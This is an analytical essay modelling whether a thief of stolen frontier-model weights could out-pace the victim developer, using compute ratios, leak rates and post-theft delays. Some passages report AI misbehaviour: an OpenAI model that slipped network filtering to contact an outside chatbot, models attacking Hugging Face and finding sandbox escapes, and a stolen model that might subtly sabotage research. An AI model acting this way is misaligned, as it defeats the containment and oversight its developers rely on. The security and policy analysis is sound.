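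That answer concerns one developer over time. A victim and a thief may train models of very different sizes on the same day, and the same design then gives a larger benefit to whoever trains the larger model. Epoch AI therefore expects some innovations to favour developers with a lot of compute. In a race after a theft, this would usually help the victim.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie software progress to hardware even more closely. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute, which rules out an explosion from software alone. If they are right, a thief's algorithmic progress would also slow if its supply of chips stopped growing, however good the stolen AI model was.

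### A thousand times the researchers

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses the bottleneck to argue that China would lose a race with the United States. Its essay *Why America Wins* supposes, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times as much research talent. It compares this with the scenario behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's research multiplier of 25, in which compute stays the same while AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger and every AI researcher is as productive as the best humans. The essay concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" on that scale.

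The figure of 25 is plausible but very uncertain. The simple formula with Redwood's exponent gives 1,000^0.55 ≈ 45, and the exponents that Redwood finds somewhat plausible give values from 8 to 126. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa guesses that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace, which implies almost the same exponent as Redwood's. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

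The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If spending reflected what each input contributes, the exponent on labour would be 1/7, and a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up research by a factor of only 2.7. This probably overstates the compute bottleneck, since OpenAI also uses its compute to serve customers.

The table shows how much the answer depends on σ. It uses the general formula with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and keeps compute fixed.

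| Relation between labour and compute | Speed-up from 2 times the labour | From 4 times | From 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Weak complements (σ = 0.8) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 11 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 45 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 380 |

The last column overstates the gains if a very large workforce duplicates much of its own work.

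The estimates range from no speedup to a 380-fold speedup for 1,000 times the labour, but they hardly differ for two to four times the labour, except in the extreme case of perfect complements. A fourfold advantage can therefore matter even if 1,000 times the labour brings a low return. In most rows, a rival with equal compute and four times the labour would be about twice as fast, which is more than enough to win a race. With Redwood's exponent, it could match an opponent with five times its compute.

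The essay's conclusion still holds after the theft of a sufficiently capable model, but for a different reason. Nearly all research labour then comes from running AI copies, so the side with more compute also has more labour. Suppose the copies can do everything human researchers do, and supply 1,000 times as much labour as the victim's staff. If that staff counts as one unit of labour, the victim has 1,001 units in total. A thief with four times the staff and the same number of copies has 1,004, an advantage of 0.3%.

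### What human staff still add

Human researchers matter more as long as AI can't do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, so fast progress on the automated ones can't fully make up for slow progress on the others. People still have to choose the questions for models like those of late 2026, so a thief with such a model and a weak research staff would progress slowly even if it had plenty of chips.

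In the task model, more efficient AI gets more research out of each chip, and more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. Greater capability therefore helps a thief with weaker staff more than it helps the victim. As a rough illustration, human work and automated work can be treated as inputs to the simple kind of formula used above, with the thief having the victim's compute but only half its human research strength.

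| Weight of human work in research | Thief's speed relative to the victim's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

The acceleration is therefore not quite symmetric. The same model speeds up the thief's research by a larger factor than the victim's, because it replaces the kind of work at which the thief was worse. The thief's speed rises towards the victim's but doesn't exceed it. Still, the victim should not count on its staff's labour to keep it ahead once AI does nearly all the research. The victim's staff also know things that the thief's do not, and this separate advantage may last longer.

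### How much compute the victim can divert

If AI does nearly all the research, the disagreement about σ has little effect on which side is faster. Suppose the thief has c times as much compute as the victim and uses all of it for research, as efficiently as the victim would. It can then run c times as many copies of the AI and c times as many experiments. In the formulas above, changing both inputs by the same factor changes research effort by that factor, whatever σ is. The thief's research effort is therefore c times what the victim's would be if the victim used all its compute for research.

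Now suppose the victim diverts some of its compute to other uses, such as customers or safety work. If it diverts a share d, it keeps 1 − d for research. At the same software level, the thief is faster only if c > 1 − d, that is, if

d > 1 − c.

A thief with 30% of the victim's compute is slower unless the victim diverts more than 70% of its own compute away from research. This holds even if twice the effort gives less than twice the progress, because both sides face the same diminishing returns and the side with more compute in research is still faster. The victim in the running example could therefore divert half its compute and still be faster.

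Past the threshold, the thief still has to close the existing lead before it is ahead. If the victim in that example diverted three quarters of its compute, its speed would fall to 5 ordinary months per month against the thief's 7.07. The thief would then need about six weeks to close a lead of 3 ordinary months.

While people still do part of the work, differences in staff can shift the threshold. Suppose human work has a weight of 0.2, and the thief has half the victim's compute but staff who are twice as good. The thief would then be faster once the victim diverted about 40% of its compute, instead of the 50% required if their staff were equally good. If the thief's staff were weaker than the victim's, the victim would have to divert more than 50%.

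Worse chips work in the victim's favour. If a unit of the thief's compute does only a fraction q of the research that a unit of the victim's does, the condition becomes

d > 1 − qc.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. With equal budgets, a Chinese thief would get 1/1.6 = 62.5% as much compute as an American victim, so the victim could divert up to 37.5% of its compute and still be at least as fast as the thief. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system meant to rival Nvidia's best servers, needs about twice the chip and memory area for the same performance.

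This penalty is easy to count twice. Researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which adjust for how many operations a chip can perform per second and so already include much of the disadvantage of slower chips. But the unit is based on peak performance, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A further penalty is reasonable if the thief's chips are poorly connected, short of memory or hard to program.

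### How the ratio could flip

Most of the likely thieves have far less compute than the leading American developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If chips cost them the same, either company would have less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic would have to divert over 90% before such a thief was faster. These are the latest estimates for the larger players:

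| Holder | H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| China, from estimates of smuggling through 2025 | about 2 million | 1.1 |
| China, from estimates of demand | about 2.8 million | 1.6 |

The figures for the two American companies come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the number smuggled into China at 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total, but it could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The demand-based estimate comes from a ChinaTalk writer, who says the method involves more guesswork but got nearly the same answer as a colleague who counted supply.

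A thief could overtake its victim if customers took up enough of the victim's compute. Most thieves currently seem to be far from having this advantage, since the majority of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion this year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In a hypothetical example from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable. A thief with two thirds as much compute as the company would already be slightly faster if it put all of it into this research. Larsen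 and Dean want developers to slow AI down by moving compute from this research to customers and safety work. They estimate that capping the research at 15% of a developer's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A developer that kept to this cap would be slower than any thief with more than 15% of its compute, unless the thief also slowed down.

A state could also reverse the ratio by pooling its companies' compute in one project. *Why America Wins* assumes that China combines about two thirds of its compute, giving its project 10% of the world's total against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The thief would then have between half and two thirds of the victim's compute. On the newer estimates in the table, the same two thirds of China's chips would come to between 1.3 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 to 1.1 times what OpenAI had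 at the end of 2025. On the lower estimate, OpenAI would have had to divert about a fifth of its compute for such a project to be faster. On the higher estimate, the project would have been faster even if OpenAI had diverted none. Against Anthropic, it would have had the advantage from the start. These ratios overstate the thief's position, because pooling would take chips away from everything else Chinese companies do with them, and much of the hardware would be mismatched and spread over many sites. The gap is also growing. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, while Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the compute sold has fallen to just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. If China's compute grew only as fast as the world's in 2026, the pooled project would end the year with about 0.6 to 0.8 times OpenAI's compute.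 The United States could pool its compute too, and it has much more, since five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count.

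## Establishing what the thief does not get, and what it has in addition

Each side's compute determines how quickly it can look for better methods, and the methods it already has determine where it starts. Stealing the weights doesn't give both sides the same starting point. The thief doesn't get most of the knowledge that went into the model, but it may have useful methods of its own that the victim has never seen.

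### What the weights reveal

A weights file contains a list of tensors (blocks of numbers) with their sizes and often descriptive names. A competent engineer can work out much of the architecture from these. The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests finding a missing detail, such as the formula a network applies between its layers, by trying the standard ones and checking which works best. One contributor guesses that rebuilding a very unusual model from the tensors alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. That range is too wide to be much use, but a thief should rarely have to do this, since one who can reach the weights can probably also reach some of the code.

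The architecture is only a small part of what the victim knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, also lists training algorithms, ways of selecting and cleaning data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it efficiently. The report notes that weights can reveal some of these innovations. But stolen weights mainly let the thief use one model, whereas a good method can improve every model the thief trains from then on.

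Researchers have had some success inferring training data from weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. They then searched public text for documents that would change the weights in the same direction. A model trained on these documents scored 80% at sorting news articles, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the real data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used a similar comparison to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each source. Their estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and about 10 for GPT-2, both small models.

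These methods would give a thief less than the numbers suggest. They require the model from before fine-tuning, which the thief has only if it stole that too. They also recover only fine-tuning data, and the experiments used models far smaller than today's best. Some of what outsiders have learned from a large developer's weights is rather trivial. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis of a model whose weights OpenAI released, found evidence that the training data for GPT-5 included phrases from adult websites.

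### What comes out when the thief runs the model

A thief can also learn about the training data by running the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted language models with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. This marker appears only in the later stages of training, and the models produced examples much like the ones from those stages, some of them nearly identical. The researchers then trained a model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, though it scored 50% instead of 66% on a test of following instructions. They also recovered questions and answers used in reinforcement learning, and training on those gave most of the original improvement.

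Customers of a closed model can't normally control these markers, but someone who holds the weights can. A theft of weights therefore probably exposes the data from the later stages of training more than any other part of the recipe. But the extracted examples don't show how the victim produced its data, what it threw away, or why.

Banerjee expects that a thief could get trade secrets out of the stolen model simply by asking, if the victim trained it on internal documents or if it kept learning while it worked at the company. A reader objected that developers are unlikely to put such secrets into their training data.

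An internal document has been extracted from a model before, though it contained no research secrets. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss, without having the weights, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text of 14,000 tokens (word fragments) about its own character and values. Ten further attempts gave almost exactly the same text. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on a real document and that most of the extracted versions were fairly faithful to it. But Anthropic wanted Claude to absorb this document, and the company has no similar reason to teach a public model how to train its successor.

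It might have such a reason with an internal research model. An AI that knows the company's code, past experiments and researchers' habits should be more useful to that company. In April 2026 Meta began collecting detailed data on workplace activity to improve its AI systems, but paused the programme after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). If developers train their research models on such material, the models most worth stealing will also reveal the most about the victim's methods.

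### What stays with the victim

Even then, the thief would lack the victim's most recent work. By the time the thief copies the weights, the victim has probably begun on the next model, and the plans, half-finished training runs and early results are in the victim's documents and its researchers' heads. The researchers also have many practical skills that nobody has written down. Weapons have been hard to copy partly because they depend on similar unwritten skills.

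The victim also knows which ideas have failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the importance of knowing what does not work as a theme of their discussions with experts. Knowing about failed experiments saves a lot of work, but they leave little trace in the weights. Suppose the next improvement is one of 20 plausible ideas, and the victim has already ruled out ten of the others. With the same model and computers, the thief would need 10.5 experiments on average to find it, and the victim would need 5.5. The thief would be about half as fast until it had repeated the victim's failures.

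This advantage should survive the automation of research better than the victim's advantage in labour. AI agents that run experiments for the victim also produce failures, notes and code, which stay on the victim's computers unless someone steals them separately.

### Why the secrets may leak anyway

Secrets take up far less space than weights, so they are harder to contain. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper to *AI 2027*, treats protecting the two as separate problems. A thief of weights has to move about 2 terabytes out of a data centre. For secrets, Dean considers the 10 kilobytes of text that contain a month's most important new information, and counts the defence as broken if the thief gets 1 kilobyte of it, or about a paragraph. Dean says the weights are around a million times larger, but these figures make them two billion times larger.

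A developer can protect its weights by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres, but an employee can still remember a secret that fits in a paragraph. Dean estimated in 2025 that about 1,000 people at the leading American companies had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. The forecast for 2026 was that about 2,000 people at the leading company would have this access and that up to 1% of them, or about 20, would be leaking to the other side. Dean's rate is a rough guess based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, but even at a tenth of that rate, about two people would be leaking.

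The experts RAND consulted were also more worried about secrets leaking through people than through computers. They considered it highly feasible for even attackers with few resources to get secrets from human sources. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short, and the experts said that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

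Leaks are not inevitable, though. Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage. He thinks that only dozens of people at a developer need to know how to implement a particular breakthrough. Long and complicated secrets are also safer than short ones, because nobody can memorise a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.

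Still, a thief with enough access to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, and Banerjee thinks so as well. In the running example, the thief starts 3 ordinary months behind, partly because it lacks the victim's methods. If it stole those as well, it would start closer, but the victim would still pull away by 2.93 ordinary months per calendar month because the thief has only half the compute.

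### What the thief adds of its own

After the theft, the thief can combine the victim's methods with its own, while the victim still has only its own methods. This is the weak point in the premise that the victim has at least as much know-how as the thief, and it is one way a theft could put the thief ahead immediately.

A company that is behind may well have methods the leader could use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Partly because of new methods, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute.

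In the running example, suppose the thief has methods of its own that are worth 4 ordinary months when added to the stolen model. Without them it would start 3 ordinary months behind the victim, so with them it starts 1 ordinary month ahead. The victim is still faster, so it retakes the lead after about ten days. To stay ahead for a year, the thief would need methods worth 38 ordinary months.

In the forecast, Chinese companies are about six months behind the American leader until they steal the weights. Dean thinks they are unlikely to find anything before then that would help the leader. They therefore have little reason to hide their work, and the leader can read whatever they publish. So on the day of the theft, the thief may have few useful methods that the leader lacks, and it may develop more only afterwards.

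### What a follower saves

Another argument in the thief's favor is that it avoids development costs that the leader had to pay. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower that obtains GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. The follower doesn't have to steal the model, since a company that buys access to GPT-8 could do the same. This argument challenges the common belief that using AI to improve AI will secure the position of today's leaders.

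Stealing a model saves the thief money. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The final training run can be a small part of a developer's costs. DeepSeek reported that the final run for V3 took $5.6 million of compute, not counting earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

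But OpenAI has already paid for GPT-7, and that expense doesn't slow it down now. On the day the follower gets GPT-8, both companies next have to build GPT-9. OpenAI has had GPT-8 for longer and has probably started. The follower finishes GPT-9 first only if it does the remaining work faster or if OpenAI loses time.

The follower can turn its savings into speed by spending them on research, mainly on chips. In the running example, it would have to double its compute just to match the victim. Savings of a few hundred million dollars won't pay for that if the victim is a leading developer. They are only about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by spring 2026.

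The follower argument is stronger as a point about incentives. If followers can always get the newest model for a fraction of its cost, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. The leader might then slow down for lack of money. A secret theft is less likely to have this effect than open copying, because the thief can't easily sell what it took. Banerjee expects the victim could use its larger supply of chips and its economies of scale to undercut a service based on the stolen model.

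Developers can also try to keep followers away from their best models by using them only internally or limiting how much outsiders may run them, but neither measure helps once someone has the weights.

### One theft compared with continuing access

A single theft gives the thief what the victim knew at the time. A spy who stays in place, or an intruder who keeps reading the victim's files, also passes on what the victim discovers later. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said in 2024 that he assumed China was downloading all American AI research and code every night.

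Continuing access is much more dangerous for the victim, because it undermines the premise that each side's speed depends only on its own model and resources. The thief also benefits from the victim's computers and staff. It knows everything the victim knew a short time ago, plus its own findings. It is ahead if the findings the victim lacks are worth more than the progress the victim has made since then.

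If the thief starts with no private findings, this gives

time until the thief passes = (delay × victim's speed) / (thief's speed × share of its findings that are new).

The following numbers are invented, like those in the running example, and the arithmetic is this reference's own. The victim makes 10 ordinary months of progress per calendar month, and the thief can use each of the victim's findings half a calendar month later, so the thief is 5 ordinary months behind. The thief's own research produces 7.07 ordinary months of progress per calendar month, but 80% of that duplicates the victim's work, which would have reached the thief anyway. The remaining 20% adds 1.41 ordinary months of progress per calendar month, so the thief closes the gap of 5 ordinary months and passes the victim after about 3.5 calendar months.

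| Share of the thief's research that duplicates the victim's | New findings per calendar month (ordinary months) | Time until the thief passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.07 | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 3.54 | 1.4 months |
| 80% | 1.41 | 3.5 months |
| 90% | 0.71 | 7.1 months |
| 95% | 0.35 | 14 months |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The thief overtakes the developer even though it does research more slowly, and its lead then keeps growing by 1.41 ordinary months per month. This doesn't happen in Gan's model. Gan measures knowledge on a single scale, so the follower learns nothing more from the leader once the two are level. In reality, two sides can be equally advanced and still know different things.

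It is hard to say how much research the two sides would duplicate. They start from the same published literature and run copies of the same model, so they will probably often try the same things. But a thief that can see the victim's plans can deliberately work on something else. Good spying therefore both shortens the delay and reduces duplication.

The example also assumes that everything leaks. If the thief misses a tenth of the victim's progress and doesn't rediscover it, the thief loses 1 ordinary month per month. Its net gain is then only 0.41 ordinary months per month, and it needs a year to pass the victim. If it misses a fifth, it never passes. Dean's forecast involves much less spying, since Dean counts the defence as broken when a tenth of the month's most important information gets out. If that brought the thief a tenth of the victim's progress, it would add at most 1 ordinary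 month per month to the thief's own 7.07, and the thief would still be slower than the victim. To overtake, the thief would need something close to Andreessen's nightly downloads.

### How the victim can stay ahead despite a leak

The victim may cut off the thief's access, especially since discovering a theft is likely to lead to tighter security. In the example, if the victim does this after two months, the thief is still 2.2 ordinary months behind and loses ground from then on. If the victim takes six months, the thief is 3.5 ordinary months ahead, and the victim needs about five weeks to retake the lead. The thief therefore needs continued access to keep its lead, unless it reaches some decisive level of capability first.

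Closing access can be hard. xAI spent months training its coding models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. Anthropic revoked xAI's official access in January, but xAI's engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary. A spy would give a follower more than this kind of distillation does, and would also be harder to find than a customer.

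The thief's ideas may also add less to the victim's than the example assumes. Two methods can solve the same problem, so that using both is hardly better than using one. Some methods work only with a particular architecture or kind of chip, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count how easily an idea transfers as part of its value. A thief with few chips may have developed methods mainly to cope with that shortage. If its new findings keep only half their value when combined with the victim's methods, the thief needs about 7 months to overtake the victim instead of 3.5.

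The victim can also discover the thief's ideas for itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an idea's "shelf life", the time for which it remains valuable, ranges from weeks to years. Suppose the victim gets each of the thief's new ideas after a fixed time, in addition to its own 10 ordinary months of progress per month. The thief's stock of private ideas then stops growing once the victim starts getting the oldest ones. At 80% duplication, the stock reaches the necessary 5 ordinary months only if each idea stays private for more than 3.5 months. If the victim has to use part of its own research to find these ideas, about 3 months is enough.

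In 3.5 months, the victim makes 35 ordinary months of progress. The thief would therefore need a steady supply of ideas that the victim's researchers, working without AI, would have missed for almost three years. At 50% duplication, ideas they would have missed for 14 ordinary months would be enough. Some ideas probably stay hidden that long, but it would be surprising if most did, particularly when both sides use the same model to look for them.

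The victim can also learn of the thief's findings by reading its publications, hiring its staff or spying on it. Dean expects China to make this harder after a theft by separating its researchers into groups that know little of each other's work and monitoring them closely. But leaks in both directions favour the faster side. If the victim also learned of the thief's findings after half a month, it would lack only about 0.7 ordinary months' worth of them at any time, while the thief would lack 5 ordinary months' worth of the victim's.

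## Counting delays and reactions after the theft

In the running example, the victim leads by 3 ordinary months when the thief gets the model running. At a speed of 10, the victim makes that much progress in nine days, so the example assumes that the thief has a brand-new model doing research little more than a week after the theft. Few thieves would be that quick, and a slower one gives the victim more time to stop and investigate.

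### Turning days into progress

If the victim stops research completely, it loses the number of days stopped times its research multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, a ten-day stop sets it back 100 ordinary days, or 3.3 ordinary months. If research only slows down, the loss is proportional to the drop in speed, so 20 days at half speed and the same multiplier also set it back 3.3 ordinary months.

The thief's delays count at the victim's speed, because the victim keeps working while the thief sets up. Suppose the stolen version is 60 days old by the time it does useful research for the thief. The victim has then moved on by 600 ordinary days, or 20 ordinary months, even if the thief lacks none of its methods. A thief with a speed of 7.07 needs 85 days to cover that distance. The victim could therefore stop for 85 days before the thief passed it, compared with 13 days in the original example.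 In general,

longest safe stop = age of the stolen version × victim's speed / thief's speed.

The multiplier is part of both speeds, so it cancels, and a better model no longer shortens the safe stop.

The victim can stop work for the full 85 days without being overtaken only if it has worked normally until the thief is ready. If it stops on the day the thief copies a new model, it builds no lead during the set-up time, and the thief passes it after 60 days, as soon as the copy is running. Each day of normal work before the stop adds 0.41 days to how long the stop can last.

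### What holds up the thief

The thief has to take whatever version it can reach. If the victim finishes a better model every three months and the thief steals the latest one at a random time, the copy is on average six weeks old on the day of the theft. At the victim's speed of 10, those six weeks equal 15 months of progress at ordinary speed. A thief with lasting access can get a newer copy by waiting for a training run to end.

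The thief then has to run the model on its own chips. Engineers tune the software that runs a large model to a particular kind of hardware, and a thief with the same hardware can reuse most of that work if it stole the code too. A thief with different chips has to rewrite the low-level routines, spread the model over machines with a different amount of memory, and check that the answers are still correct. It can probably get a slow version working early and use it to help with the rest, so for part of this delay it has the model but runs it at reduced speed.

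Before a model can do research, it also needs software that lets it edit code, start experiments, keep notes and share results with other copies. A thief that already uses its own agents can adapt the software it has, while one that is far behind has to build much of it. No public case shows how long all this takes. Hosting companies often offer a newly released open-weight model within days, but the developers of such models publish instructions and code for running them.

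Finally, the thief may not trust a model that it did not train. The victim could have trained the model to refuse certain work, or to put subtle errors into research when it runs in an unfamiliar environment. The thief can retrain a model that refuses openly. It can also test for errors with problems whose answers are known, but these tests might miss rare sabotage. If people have to check the model's results, the checking will slow the thief long after the model is running.

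Developers have trouble controlling even the models they trained. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the network filtering on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. A stolen model that did this could reveal the theft, so the thief has its own reason to isolate the model carefully, which takes more time.

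Different teams can work on these problems at the same time, so adding up the separate delays would overstate the total. But the age of the copy on the day of the theft always counts in full toward that total.

### What holds up the victim

A victim that discovers a theft must first find out how it happened, and may stop research while it investigates. It may then lock down its research systems, limit which employees can use the best models, and test new models for longer before using them internally. The table converts some invented durations into lost progress, assuming the victim has a speed of 10 and a month has 30 days.

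| Reaction | Duration | Speed lost (ordinary months per month) | Progress lost (ordinary months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop to investigate | 3 days | 10 | 1.0 |
| Lockdown at half speed | 14 days | 5 | 2.3 |
| Restricted staff access | 90 days | 1 | 3.0 |
| Testing a new model that would raise the speed from 10 to 12 | 14 days | 2 | 0.9 |

The total is 7.3 ordinary months, so a victim with a lead of 20 would easily stay ahead. Even with a lead of 3, the victim would stay ahead if it took the first three measures one after another. Its lead would fall to about 1.3 ordinary months after 17 days and then grow again. Of the victim's possible reactions, a long complete stop is the dangerous one.

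OpenAI has slowed down twice this year for security reasons, though neither case was a theft. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first slowdown, in August, to an attack by the company's models on the AI platform Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that after the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations.

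In the September pause, OpenAI went further and suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. AI agents can do little research without tools, so this was probably closer to a complete stop, although staff may still have had weaker models. OpenAI also abandoned the training run of the model that had got out and planned a new run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company was training frontier models again by 24 October.

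A lockdown can take longer than planned because a careful search finds more problems. Before resuming, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

Some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, according to *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report. If the victim in the running example monitored all its research activity this way, which is an extreme case, monitoring would take a sixth of its research compute. The victim's speed would fall from 10 to about 9.1, still well above the thief's 7.07.

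A victim of theft might also react less strongly than OpenAI did, because stopping research doesn't get a stolen model back, whereas stopping a developer's own misbehaving agents ends the danger. Stopping after a theft protects only the next model and any secrets the thief hasn't yet taken, and the victim would have to weigh that against the progress it would lose.

### Why a delayed training run costs so little

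A delay can sound much longer than it is. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

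If Anthropic had a multiplier of 2 and had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have lost 84 ordinary days, or nearly three months. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, published on 1 December, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The project thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. At a multiplier of 2, a developer that stopped completely for 2 to 3 days would lose 4 to 6 ordinary days.

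The difference arises because research continues while the training run is delayed. Staff and AI agents still test ideas with the models they have, and they can use the chips the run would have used. They can apply what they discover to the run, so the model is finished later but should be somewhat better. The main loss is that the next model starts helping with research six weeks late.

A rough calculation shows the size of this loss. If the new model would make research a fraction g faster, a delay of D days costs D × g ordinary days for each unit of the old speed. Making that up at the new, higher speed takes

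D × g / (1 + g) days.

For a delay of 42 days, the loss is 2 days if the new model speeds up research by 5%, 3.8 days if it speeds it up by 10%, and 21 days if it doubles the speed. So delaying a run could lose much more time if each new model were a much better researcher than the last. This calculation ignores the freed chips and the better recipe, both of which reduce the loss.

How much a paused developer loses is an old question in the debate about slowing AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, in which a developer that resumes larger training runs either jumps back to where it would have been without the pause or continues at the old rate and loses the full length of the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between. Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay is very close to the first extreme.

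A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubts that the delay is a real sacrifice, and suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter replies that Anthropic is making other sacrifices. For example, it has moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

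If that transfer lasts, it may well set Anthropic back more than the delay does. Suppose the employees supplied 5% of Anthropic's research labour. With Redwood's exponent of 0.55, research would slow by about 2.8%, which adds up to ten days over a year.

The security improvements can also be worth making for the sake of the lag alone. In the running example, the theft cuts the calendar lag from about 127 days to 13, so a precaution that shortens that lag by 2 or 3 days is worth taking if it reduces the chance of such a theft by about 2 or 3 percentage points.

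### Waiting before a new model does research

As an experiment, Anthropic will also apply a shorter delay to each model that advances the frontier, waiting 14 days after training before using the model for research on improving capabilities. It has already limited internal use of one frontier model while tests continued and staff strengthened the controls, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

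Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps up the wait. He estimates that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it applies to every small model improvement from January 2027. His estimates are all medians of wide distributions.

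Short waits can add up. The wait with each new model sets the developer back 14 × g / (1 + g) days, so ten models that each make research 11% faster would together set it back about two weeks. If models improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, each wait also sets the developer back further.

A waiting period makes theft more attractive in one respect, since the thief could use a new model for research before the victim does. Suppose the new model doubles research speed. While the victim waits, it still works at 10 times the ordinary speed, and the thief could work at 14.1 times despite having half the compute. If the thief needs 60 days to set up, it gains nothing from a 14-day wait. With a 90-day wait, it would be faster than the victim for 30 days and gain about 4 ordinary months, although the victim would have moved 20 ordinary months ahead by the time the thief started. If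 the new model makes research only 20% faster, the thief would work at 8.5 times the ordinary speed, and the victim would stay faster even during the wait.

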